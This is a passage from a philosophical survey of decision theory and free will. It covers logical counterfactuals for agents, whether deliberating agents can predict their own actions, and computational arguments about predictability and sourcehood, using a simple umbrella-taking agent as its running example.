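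Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear whether a satisfactory general method exists, or even whether their questions about broken laws of logic are meaningful. One later idea was that the length of a proof might help separate real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a short program for which this fails, and the troll bridge began as an illustration of the same point. Functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm, also depends on a solution. Levinstein and Soares, who defend the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, grant that stating it fully requires a theory of logical counterfactuals. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats this as one of the main challenges to the theory.

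Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the problem looks easier than it is because we describe the two notes from outside the situation, where we can imagine plugging in different agents, some of which take the 5 and some the 10. We have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, as McCarthy does when he cuts the wires. The agent can't observe this division from inside, because its own code is part of the world it is reasoning about. People do somehow manage to reason about actions they won't take. If you ask someone who is about to take $10 what would happen if she took the $5, she may say that she'd have to be blind to do that, but she still sees that she would end up with only $5.

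One could deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While an agent is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, and it can use implications such as "if I take the 10, I get 10" to decide. Afterwards, every implication about an action it didn't take is trivially true, but the agent no longer needs them. On this view nobody has to suppose anything impossible, and "could" has only its epistemic sense. But spurious proofs are still a danger while the agent is deciding, so it needs something like Nesov's rule, which brings back the problem of the troll. Anyone who already knows what the agent did will also find it hard to say whether it chose well.

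Another possibility is to suppose that the code would have been different. Say a robot reads its code, finds that it is program A, and turns left. On this view, had it turned right, it would have been some other program, B, and would have read B instead. This closely resembles Dorr's view that if the judge had raised his hand, the remote past would have been slightly different. Supposing that the code would have been different involves no contradiction, and a proof that program A turns left no longer implies anything absurd about turning right.

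The difficulty is that a world in which the robot runs program B may differ from ours in other ways. Suppose the robot has learnt from long experience that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. A robot that would turn right after that experience must have come from unusual programmers, perhaps in a world where turning right pays $100. If our robot imagines that world when it considers turning right, it may turn right expecting $100 and collect $5. Defenders can reply that it is even stranger to imagine a program designed to earn as much as possible turning right with the same code and the same experience. Neither side has a worked-out theory of which alternative programs an agent should consider.

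In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski was optimistic about an approach that seemed to deal with all these problems, including the troll, but he had not yet managed to construct an agent that used it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport report some progress in *Understanding Trust* (2025) on the related question of when an agent will keep its own design over time. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must first prove that their actions meet some standard, and they sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. Those results concern whether an agent would go on trusting its way of choosing, so they don't supply the missing account of what it should suppose about the actions it won't take.

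## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own action

An agent that proves too much about its own output can end up taking a $5 note instead of a $10 one. Some philosophers think agents shouldn't predict their own actions, at least while they are still deciding. An act credence is an agent's credence, while deliberating, that it will take a given option. Isaac Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that rational agents should not have act credences.

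Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, separates a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, a deliberating agent has no act credences of 0 or 1, so it is never certain what it will do. On the strong version, it has no act credences at all. An onlooker can still predict the agent's action on either version, and most defenders accept that agents can predict their own later decisions. For example, the umbrella agent may think on Monday that it will probably take its umbrella on Friday.

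Gilboa's view that rational agents must suspend some of their self-knowledge is closely related to the thesis. But the thesis concerns ordinary agents, not contrary ones like Bob in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), who tries to falsify any prediction he sees.

### Nothing left to rule out

Levi's argument applies most directly to an agent that always maximises expected utility. Suppose the umbrella agent's credence in rain is 0.4, so that taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it has 6. The argument then runs:

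1. The agent is certain that it will choose rationally, which here means taking the option with the highest expected utility.
2. It works out that this option is taking the umbrella.
3. So it is certain that it won't leave the umbrella. Leaving it is no longer a serious possibility, meaning one that is consistent with everything the agent is certain of.
4. An action is available to an agent only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility.
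5. So taking the umbrella is the only available action.
6. The rule "take the best available action" therefore has nothing to rule out.

Levi accepts that an agent could be in this position without contradicting itself. But he thinks principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out some of the available options, and he calls the alternative "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He gives up act credences because he thinks they commit an agent to the first step, for a reason to do with betting.

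The result is a problem only if the agent uses the rule to guide itself. Levi's 1989 essay *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice* distinguishes this use of rational principles from their use in predicting behaviour and as blueprints for rational automata. The programmer who wrote the umbrella program used the rule as a blueprint. It serves her purposes because it determines which of two outputs the program gives, whether or not the program ever represents both as possible.

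*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) objects that a rational agent needn't be certain of its own rationality, since its evidence may leave some doubt. Hájek adds that being certain of choosing rationally is different from being certain what one will choose. Until the agent has done the multiplication, leaving the umbrella remains a serious possibility. An ideally rational agent might see the answer immediately, but then it wouldn't deliberate at all. Hájek says the thesis should then be that "rationality crowds out deliberation".

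This fits the umbrella agent well, because it is never certain of its action while it is still deliberating. But Levi would say that leaving the umbrella is not an option in the short interval after the agent finishes the calculation and before it acts. Whether he is right depends on the fourth step, which Rabinowicz calls controversial and grants only for the sake of argument. Hájek thinks that someone who is certain he will order red wine is still able to order white.

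Leaving the umbrella is also still an option by McCarthy's test with the cut wires. If an agent's options are whatever its outputs could bring about, the rule of maximising expected utility excludes some of them, even for an agent that is certain to follow it. Levi's argument shows only that an agent has no alternatives in the epistemic sense once it knows which option is best and knows that it will take that option.

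### Betting on one's own umbrella

Levi starts from the practice of measuring credences by bets. If an agent would pay at most 90 for a bet that pays 200 if it rains, its credence in rain is 90/200, or 0.45. It seems natural to measure act credences in the same way.

Suppose someone offers the umbrella agent a bet that pays 3 if it leaves its umbrella. At a price of 1, the agent can buy the bet and leave the umbrella, which is worth 6 + 3 − 1 = 8. That is better than the 7 it gets by refusing the bet and taking the umbrella. At a price of 2.5, buying the bet and leaving the umbrella is worth only 6.5, so the agent refuses. The most it would pay is 2, which suggests a credence of 2/3 that it will leave the umbrella. But that figure depends on the size of the bet:

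| Payout if the agent leaves the umbrella | Highest price it would pay | Price divided by payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | about 0.67 |
| 30 | 29 | about 0.97 |

The highest price the agent will pay is the payout minus 1, where 1 is how much better it is to take the umbrella than to leave it. So the price reflects the agent's utilities, not its credence. Wolfgang Spohn made this point in 1977, in a passage Rabinowicz quotes, arguing that net gain matters to someone betting on her own action and the odds do not.

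Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by people's willingness to gamble. They compare an agent's choices to a bank of switches that the agent can set as it likes. The settings reveal what the agent believes about the rest of the world. Offering the agent a reward for a particular setting just gives it a new reason to choose that setting.

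Levi considers a bet on the action the agent prefers. The umbrella agent would pay the full 3 for a bet that pays 3 if it takes its umbrella, because taking the umbrella and winning the bet is worth 7 + 3 − 3 = 7, still more than leaving it. If prices measured credences, the agent would be certain that it will take the umbrella, as the first step of Levi's argument says. But the price it would pay for a bet of the same size on leaving the umbrella gives a credence of 2/3. These credences add up to more than 1, so the two prices can't both measure credences.

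Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that the agent would accept a package of the bet and the action. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if she has any doubt that she will swerve. Similarly, an agent with doubts about whether it will take the umbrella shouldn't pay 3 for a bet that can at best return the 3. Levi replies that the agent controls both parts of the package, and that an agent with such doubts is treating the action as outside its control and is no longer deliberating about it.

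Levi seems right about the case he describes, but it gives his conclusion little support. The more completely an agent controls both the bet and the action, the less the price it would pay for the bet can show about what it expects to do. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its own options, and concludes that credences need not match betting rates. Hájek agrees, and gives an example that involves no decision. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it.

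Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal an act credence. Suppose the umbrella agent has a credence of 0.1 that it will leave its umbrella, so that a bet paying 3 if it does is worth 0.3. Someone asks it to commit to trading this bet at a set price, without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell. At a price of 0.5 it would lose 0.2 on average as the buyer, and at 0.1 it would lose 0.2 on average as the seller. If it judges the offer by the worse of the two possibilities, it will accept only at 0.3. Since it doesn't know which side of the bet it will be on, the commitment gives it no new reason to take or leave the umbrella. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is very rare, but an act credence can be meaningful even if it is hard to measure.

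### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn says in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* that his main argument has always been simpler: act credences play no part in working out which option is best, so a model of a decision should leave them out.

The formulas mostly support him. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A for a causal decision theorist as

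U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. The agent's credence that it will do A does not appear. In evidential decision theory it appears and then cancels out. Say the umbrella agent has a credence of 0.1 that it will leave the umbrella and 0.06 that it will leave it and stay dry. Its credence in staying dry given that it leaves the umbrella is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. If the credences were 0.5 and 0.3 instead, the answer would still be 0.6. Only an act credence of 0 causes trouble, because the agent can't divide by it.

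Joyce concludes that act credences are harmless. In passages that Liu and Price quote, he agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". But an agent can avoid the fallacy by keeping its act credences out of its calculations of expected utility. Joyce thinks an agent also needs these credences to understand how its behaviour comes about. An agent that thinks an action is under its control believes that deciding on the action will cause the action. Its beliefs about what it will decide therefore give it beliefs about what it will do.

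Rabinowicz suggests a more practical use. An agent with limited time might give less thought to unattractive options it is unlikely to take. He also asks why an agent should discard a credence that does no harm. If it had good evidence an hour ago that it would take the umbrella, that evidence doesn't disappear when it starts deliberating.

An agent's credences about its own acts matter more when its choice is evidence about the state of the world. In a standard puzzle, a man in Damascus learns that he has an appointment with Death tomorrow, and he can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will choose and will be waiting there, and his predictions are nearly always right. As the man becomes more confident that he will flee, he becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying looks better. For the same reason, fleeing looks better as he becomes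 more confident that he will stay.

Hájek describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent deliberates by repeatedly adjusting its credences about which action it will take. The agent starts undecided and becomes more confident that it will take whichever options are better than its current average. If the umbrella agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each action, its average is 6.5. Taking the umbrella is worth more than that, so its credence in taking it rises until it is practically 1. The man in Damascus, if he cares only about surviving, settles at 0.5 for each city. Frank Arntzenius, who built a decision theory on this model, counts having those credences at the end of deliberation as a decision in itself. This leaves open why the man then goes to one city and not the other, much as a tie leaves open what settles it.

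So Spohn's claim that act credences play no part in decisions holds for the umbrella agent but seems too strong in general. Although no formula counts an action's likelihood as a reason for it, the man's act credences in Damascus affect where he expects to find Death, and so what he has reason to do. Fusco's reply to Elga relied on the same kind of dependence.

Levi says that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision, and he would say the same of cases like this. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is 99% reliable in both directions. Whichever choice the agent makes, the chance that the predictor predicted it is 0.99, and whatever the predictor predicted, the chance that the agent will do it is also 0.99. Let q be the agent's credence that it will take one box and m its credence that the million is there. Then m = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), and q = 0.99m + 0.01(1 − m). The only solution is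 q = m = 0.5, so this description of the predictor requires the agent to have a particular act credence. Rabinowicz, who gives the general equations, points out that evidential decision theorists need only the first kind of reliability to calculate expected utilities. An agent can therefore face Newcomb's problem without having any act credences.

Levi also thinks the thesis creates a problem for game theory, which often assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Each player then knows that she herself is rational, and may be able to work out that she won't make certain moves. Rabinowicz replies that for most purposes each player only needs to believe that the others are rational.

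### Acts without causes

Spohn draws a conclusion about free will from his ban on act credences. He represents a decision as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the umbrella agent's diagram, one arrow might run from rain to getting wet and another from taking the umbrella to staying dry. On the standard theory of such diagrams, the pattern of probabilities among events determines where the arrows go. If the agent's model contains no probabilities for its own action, no arrow in it points to that action, so in the model the action has effects but no causes.

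Spohn says that actions are therefore undetermined from the agent's perspective, and "free in the sense relevant to the free will debate". He accepts that actions have causes. An observer's diagram of the same morning would have arrows from the forecast and the agent's utilities to the agent's action, and Spohn thinks it would be silly to object to them. The agent can also draw such arrows for next Friday, because it can predict what situation it will be in then and what it will decide.

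Spohn recognises that this may seem too easy. The agent's diagram looks like the observer's with some arrows deleted, so it seems to leave out part of the truth that the observer's diagram captures. He replies that neither perspective is primary, because observers can't finish their work without taking up the agent's perspective. Psychologists explain much of what people do by comparing it with what they rationally should do. People disagree about what rationality requires, and describing behaviour alone can't settle that disagreement.

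Spohn makes the same point with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position of every particle and all the laws of physics. To predict whether Spohn will be happy tomorrow, the demon would need the concept of happiness as well as the physics. He also thinks the demon could not understand people's talk about what they ought to do without asking itself what one ought to do.

This is a good argument that psychology needs a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't justify leaving out the arrows. A psychologist can work out what the umbrella agent ought to do and still draw an arrow from its utilities to its action. If the agent is rational, the theory of rational choice is her best reason for drawing it. The agent's action still has causes, even though the agent leaves them out of its model because they don't help it find the best option.

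Spohn also grants that he has so far explained only free action, not whether people are free to want what they want. To address that question, he proposes a "reflexive" decision theory, in which agents evaluate how their own preferences might change and steer the changes. For example, someone might cultivate a taste for good wine or fight an addiction before it takes hold. He says this theory doesn't apply to a wanton with fixed desires, so it offers little to an agent with a fixed utility function.

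### Two ways of finding out what one will do

Hájek mainly objects that the strong thesis leaves strange gaps in people's beliefs. At noon, a diner may have a credence of 0.5 that he will order red wine this evening. He has to lose this credence when he starts deliberating at seven and regain it when he has decided. The gaps also spread to beliefs about other things. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a credence that she will worry.

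Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common wherever updating takes time. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learnt something new, and she is still working out what it means. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and no other number is right yet. She also has no settled view on whether he will strike again. If deliberation is a kind of updating about what one will do, we should expect it to cause similar gaps.

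This answers the complaint about gaps, but it doesn't yet distinguish decisions from murder investigations. For that, Liu and Price use an idea that the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. Likewise, if you ask someone in the middle of deliberating what she will do, she considers the reasons for each option. She can use past behaviour to predict what somebody else will do, or what she herself will do next year, but she settles what to do now by making up her mind.

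In one example, the owner of a guest house asks a visitor whether he will have toast with his breakfast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. These are different questions, and he might answer yes to the second and still change his mind in the morning. On another morning, she asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. If he is still deciding, the second question seems to repeat the first.

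Liu and Price therefore defend a narrower thesis than Levi's. They argue that deliberation crowds out any credence that the agent bases on evidence about itself, as an onlooker would, but not the knowledge that it gains by deciding. They think Joyce agrees, since he says a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't, so Liu and Price consider the disagreement between the two largely verbal. They also grant that one can save credences about one's own acts by definition, for example by counting a phone that predicts its owner's choices as part of the owner.

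Transparency fits an expected utility maximiser unusually well, because the umbrella agent can predict what it will do the same way it decides, by working out which option has the highest expected utility. But it could also check its records, find that it has taken the umbrella on 95% of similar mornings, and have a credence of 0.95 that it will do so today before calculating any expected utilities. A computer could do both at once. Liu and Price would say that the part that checks the records is like the phone, because it bears no responsibility for the decision. That is a reasonable way to use the word "agent", but if the program's parts share a memory, the distinction seems to affect only how we use the word.

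### Marathons and lotteries

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that both sides use examples that are too easy, such as choosing a wine, where the decision is simple to carry out. Her main case, taken from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is someone who is thinking about running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Believing that she will stick to the training goes against her evidence, but it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it if she believes that she probably won't. Yet people make resolutions like this whenever they marry or give up smoking.

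Vavova compares her with a second runner who is sure to keep up the training but has only a 30% chance of winning the place she needs in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner can decide whether to train, whereas the second can't decide whether to win the lottery. If the first runner treats her 30% chance as a matter of luck, she makes a factual mistake about what she controls and may cause her own failure.

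Vavova still thinks the evidence matters. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try to quit alone in a stressful month. So deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out, and the agent keeps her credences about her own acts but uses them differently. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 2021 article on self-prediction, Stephen White similarly holds that imperfect agents have to manage their future conduct, so they need to take account of how they are likely to go wrong.

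Vavova admits that she hasn't worked out what this different use is. She suggests that the runner's credence in failing might be lower than the statistics imply, or that the statistics might be weaker evidence when the outcome is up to the runner. The difficulty for both suggestions is that keeping her earlier resolutions was also up to the runner, and she broke 70% of them, so the record already reflects her control. It seems better to say that the record is good evidence about what she will do if she prepares as she did before, and that she can prepare differently.

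This complication hardly affects the umbrella agent. It always does what it calculates is best, so it never has to consider whether it will keep a resolution.

### Whether this openness is more than ignorance

Most of these philosophers can agree that an agent's action is open from its own standpoint until it has decided, though they disagree about whether to describe this openness with credences. A deflationary reply is that the agent only lacks knowledge of what it will do, just as someone who hasn't tried the divisions doesn't know whether 8,633 is prime.

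The umbrella agent's action depends on its working out the answer, whereas 8,633 would equal 89 times 97 whether or not anyone did the divisions. If the agent had calculated with different utilities, it might have left the umbrella at home. An onlooker who does the same multiplication finds out what the agent will do, but her calculation doesn't cause the action. The agent's uncertainty is unusual because the process that ends it also causes the action.

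Joyce, following the philosopher David Velleman, thinks that agents have a special freedom in what they believe about their own decisions. As Liu and Price explain, he holds that these beliefs are self-fulfilling under the right conditions. The agent will then be right whether it becomes confident that it will take the umbrella or that it will leave it behind, so its earlier evidence need not constrain what it believes.

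Liu and Price raise a difficulty for this with a coin that has "The coin landed heads" printed on one face and "The coin landed tails" on the other. The sentence that lands face up is bound to be true, but people can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. Liu and Price conclude that if free action is special, that must be because of the process of choosing and not just because the resulting belief is true.

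In Joyce's model, that process follows expected utility, so the agent becomes more confident that it will perform an action as the action comes to look better than the alternatives. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it has 6, so the agent can only end up believing that it will take the umbrella, even though a belief that it would leave it would also have made itself true. The agent's utilities therefore still constrain what it can come to believe about its action, even though its earlier evidence does not.

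An agent's uncertainty about its own action does not satisfy an incompatibilist who requires more than one possible future. A compatibilist can say that the uncertainty ends because the agent has weighed its reasons, and that this is what it is like to be in control of an action. An ideal maximiser with a fixed utility function, though, is uncertain only until it finishes calculating the expected utilities.

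## Whether anyone can know the decision without running the computation

Someone who calculates faster than the umbrella agent, or who has watched it for a year, can know its decision before it does. Some physicists and computer scientists think that nobody can know other decisions before the agent does, and that this explains why people feel free or even helps make them free.

### A forecast that the agent can read

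In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do next. One test subject, Bob, defies any prediction he sees. If the machine gives an action a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if it gives a lower probability, he does. The machine predicts Bob very well as long as he doesn't see its forecasts. But when the researchers ask it what he will do after reading its answer, whatever number it prints gives his actual behaviour a probability of at most 50%.

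Askell traces the problem to three assumptions:

1. Prediction: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
2. Rebellion: there is a process that, when given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. Co-implementation: the rebellious process can run with the predictor's output as its input.

These can't all be true, because if the rebel received an accurate prediction, it would do something else, and the prediction would be wrong.

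Other puzzles have the same structure, and people usually respond to them by giving up one of the first two assumptions. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that there is no such program. If there were, a programmer could use it to write a rebel that checks whether it will stop and then does the opposite. The rebel would be easy to write, so we should reject Prediction. In the puzzle about a time traveller who sets out to kill her grandfather, most people reject Rebellion and conclude that she can't succeed.

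Gödel gave a less common answer. According to notes cited in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, he thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible. A mischievous person who learnt the theory could act to refute it, so Gödel concluded that no mischievous person will ever learn it. This amounts to denying Co-implementation. Askell finds such answers unsatisfying because there is usually no independent reason why the two processes could never run together. She is more willing to accept that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even if the agent uses no randomness and the predictor has full information about it.

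*Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids a similar paradox by letting the predictor answer at random. Its example is a program that queries an oracle about whether the program will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers by fair coin toss, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer counts as a mistake. But a machine that handled Bob this way would avoid errors only by giving random answers, which wouldn't tell anyone what he will do.

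A rational agent can behave like Bob. Suppose that after a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 7 to the umbrella agent and leaving it is worth 5, but the agent also enjoys defying predictions about itself, which adds 3. If someone tells the agent that it will take the umbrella, the agent leaves it, for 5 + 3 = 8. If someone tells the agent that it will leave the umbrella, the agent takes it, for 7 + 3 = 10. If defiance added only 1, the agent would take the umbrella even after hearing that it was going to, because leaving it would be worth only 6. The original umbrella agent doesn't care about defiance, so a correct prediction of its action stays correct when the agent hears it.

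Bob defies only the forecasts he sees. The researchers can hide a forecast from him until he has acted and be right 99 times in 100. When he does see a forecast, anyone else who sees it can predict him perfectly by expecting the opposite. His defiance therefore limits what people can truthfully tell him about his next action, but that action may still be as determined as the umbrella agent's.

### Predicting every decider

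The physicist Seth Lloyd thinks that limits on prediction explain why people feel free. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), he represents a decider as a program that takes a description of a question and answers yes, answers no or never answers. He uses an argument like Turing's to show that no program can work out, for every decider and question, what the decider will answer or whether it will answer at all.

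Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders whose silence at the deadline counts as a no. A dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point has to fight. Anyone can predict such a decider by running a copy of it until the deadline. But Lloyd shows that no general method of prediction always finishes in time, using a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

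The proof imagines a table with every decider that meets the deadline and every question. Its first few entries might be:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Contrary decider | no | yes | no |

Suppose a predictor could work out any entry in the table before the deadline. Someone could then use it to build a contrary decider that gives the opposite of decider 1's answer to question 1, the opposite of decider 2's answer to question 2, and so on. This decider would meet the deadline, so it should be in the table, but it differs from every decider there on at least one question. So no such predictor exists, and any general method must sometimes take longer than the deciders it predicts.

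Lloyd concludes that a decider can't in general know its decision without going through a process at least as involved as deciding, so its decision will seem open to it even if the world is deterministic. He says a compatibilist can take this to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take it to explain the illusion of free will.

Lloyd's proof shows only that no single method can predict every decider's decision in time. It doesn't establish his stronger claim that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. His own lunches are a counterexample to that claim. For years he would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would. This is consistent with the proof, because she had to predict only him, not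 every diner.

The theorem also concerns the number of computational steps, not the time they take. A predictor with a much faster computer could therefore take more steps than the decider and still finish first. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain works, and remarks that it would be demoralising to see the computer produce one's hard-won decision.

Lloyd's "Turing test" is a set of questions that a system asks itself. Does it make decisions? Does it make them by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can it model its own behaviour, at least in part? Can it predict its decisions? A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat and the umbrella program fail because they are too simple to model themselves. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system might pass, since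 it allocates memory to its own operation and cannot predict what its algorithms will decide without running them.

Neither the halting theorem nor the theorem about deadlines depends on an unproved assumption, such as that P differs from NP. That assumption means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and it matters for more ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route through a hundred towns. Without assuming that P differs from NP, we can't show that every method of finding such routes becomes slow as the number of towns grows. Even with that assumption, the difficulty would give the agent no advantage over an observer, because the agent has to find the route too.

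### A robot that believes itself free

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum think Lloyd's explanation of why deciders feel free is wrong. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), they describe a robot in a deterministic world such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The robot's brain has many processors, which compete at every tick of a clock to broadcast one small piece of information to all the others. The Blums count the winning piece as a conscious thought.

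When the robot plays chess, one processor may broadcast that there are several moves to choose from. Others suggest moves or work out what would follow, until the robot settles on the move it considers best. While this is happening, the robot knows that it has options, can evaluate them and will take whichever it judges best. The Blums think the feeling of free will comes from this knowledge, not from the robot's inability to foresee its move. Much of the work is never broadcast, so a decision can seem to come from nowhere. But the robot can rightly take credit for the decision, because it came from inside the robot.

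They define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has, but they define the exercise of free will as choosing, from two or more options, whichever seems to have the greatest utility. On this definition, choosing consists in maximising utility, so the umbrella agent's calculation does not prevent it from choosing.

The Blums say that the robot can "rightly" believe in its own free will, which is puzzling if free will is impossible by their first definition. The robot is right if it means that it is comparing options and that the comparison will determine what it does, but wrong if it means that the laws of its world allow it to make either move. List thinks that defining free will as the power to break the laws of nature requires far more than anyone needs in real life, and he prefers the Blums' definition of exercising free will.

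The Blums' account has an advantage over Lloyd's because it doesn't depend on observers being ignorant of the decision. Even if a spectator with a faster computer already knows the robot's move, the robot still has to compare its options to find it. The Blums say a decision would not be autonomous if an engineer added a processor whose contributions always win the competition, so that the robot seizes up whenever it tries to do something forbidden. A threat of pain or death doesn't remove autonomy, since the robot still decides on the basis of what it knows.

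### Results without shortcuts

Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be without following each of its molecules. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible when no such shortcut exists and getting the result requires working through essentially every step. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he illustrates this with cellular automata, systems of simple cells such as the Game of Life. He also suggests that human thought is irreducible and that this is the origin of "the apparent freedom of human will".

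Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, report Selmer Bringsjord's objection that a will can appear free without being free. They also note that Wolfram's book doesn't define irreducibility exactly. Zwirn and Delahaye later proposed that a function f is irreducible if every efficient program that computes f(n) essentially has to compute f(1) through f(n − 1) along the way. It isn't clear how many functions meet this definition.

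*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that irreducibility depends on the level of description. The motion of the air molecules in a room is chaotic, yet a short equation relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. Similarly, predicting the umbrella program's decision by tracking every electron in the computer would take an enormous calculation, but someone who knows that the program takes the umbrella whenever its credence in rain is above 0.3 only has to compare two numbers.

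*Mastering Uncertainty* goes too far, though, when it attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables. The gas equation gives the pressure of the air, not the position of any particular molecule. And for some cellular automata, no program can answer every question about what will eventually happen, however we describe them. A person's choice of breakfast might be predictable like the pressure or unpredictable like the molecule, and we would have to study people to find out which.

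### John the cook

The physicists Krumm and Müller want a computational account of what it means to be the source of an action, not just to seem free. They imagine John, an emotional cook who might make any of thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, and on others he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho.

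Suppose physics is deterministic. One night, researchers scan John and his apartment perfectly, then lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what will happen. In the morning, John makes the omelette. When the researchers open the safe, they find that he also makes the omelette in the simulation. They tell John that his thoughts that morning had no effect on his decision, because the computer needed only the scan from the night before.

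Krumm and Müller conclude that the speed of the prediction doesn't matter, because the researchers could open the safe and say the same thing even if the simulation finished after breakfast. They ask instead whether the computer could have got the answer without going through something that corresponds to John's memories of his wife. John has reason to worry if it could, but if it couldn't, the researchers are wrong to say that his thoughts had no effect, since the computer needed a copy of them. They suggest identifying John with the functional structures in his brain. The safe would then have contained another representation of John, and he would still be the source of the decision.

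This leads to their definition of computational sourcehood. A process is the computational source of its behaviour if reproducing that behaviour typically requires an almost exact, step-by-step simulation that contains everything functionally relevant about the process. Irreducibility rules out a quicker way to the result, and computational sourcehood adds the requirement that even a slower way contain a near copy of the process.

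They conjecture that many processes have this property. To state the conjecture, they use Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of computers. A universal machine U can reproduce the output of any other machine T when it receives a description of T and T's input. The conjecture is that, for a large class of machines T, every universal machine will on most inputs pass through copies of T's successive states. There should then be some way φ of reading T's states off U's:

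state of T after t steps = φ(state of U after τ(t) steps)

Here τ(t) is the number of steps U needs to simulate t steps of T. The universal machine in a standard textbook by Frederick Hennie works like this, but Krumm and Müller ask whether every universal machine must.

The conjecture can't hold for every T. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes a machine that laboriously computes a huge prime number and then outputs nothing. A universal machine could recognise that machine's description and skip computing the prime.

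Deciding which methods of reading off the states should count is harder. If any computable method is allowed, a machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would contain a copy of John, because the method could itself take the count t and simulate t steps of John. Limiting the method to a short running time doesn't prevent this. But if the method has to be simple, it will miss some genuine copies, because a universal machine could simulate John step by step while keeping nearly all of his memory in a code that is extremely hard to break.

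Krumm and Müller finally propose that the method should preserve structure, so that a small change in John's state corresponds to a small change in the simulator's. Decoding can pass this test, since changing one symbol in John's memory may change only one symbol of the coded version, but the counting machine fails it. However, they have no exact definition of a small change, and they leave the conjecture unsettled.

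If the conjecture is true, the researchers who say that John's thoughts did nothing are wrong. An incompatibilist can still object that the state of the apartment the night before fixed both the thoughts in John's head and the copies in the safe. The conjecture also leaves open where John's emotions came from, because an accurate simulation would have to include them even if a programmer had designed them.

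The umbrella program raises a further difficulty. Anyone can predict its action from a two-line table of forecasts and actions, and nothing in the table corresponds to its utilities. So the program is not the computational source of its action, even though its utilities and credences cause it. This is consistent with the conjecture, which covers a large class of machines but not all of them. But it would be strange if agents with simple, steady reasons were less the source of what they do than agents with complicated ones. List, for example, is still the source of his non-alcoholic drink orders, although they follow a one-line rule.

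### Unpredictability without choice

Difficulty of prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for choice, at least if choosing means acting on a comparison of options. Weather is hard to predict, and a storm may even have computational sourcehood if nobody can forecast it in detail without a near copy of it, but the storm does not choose where to rain. The umbrella agent is easy to predict, yet it compares two options and acts on the result.

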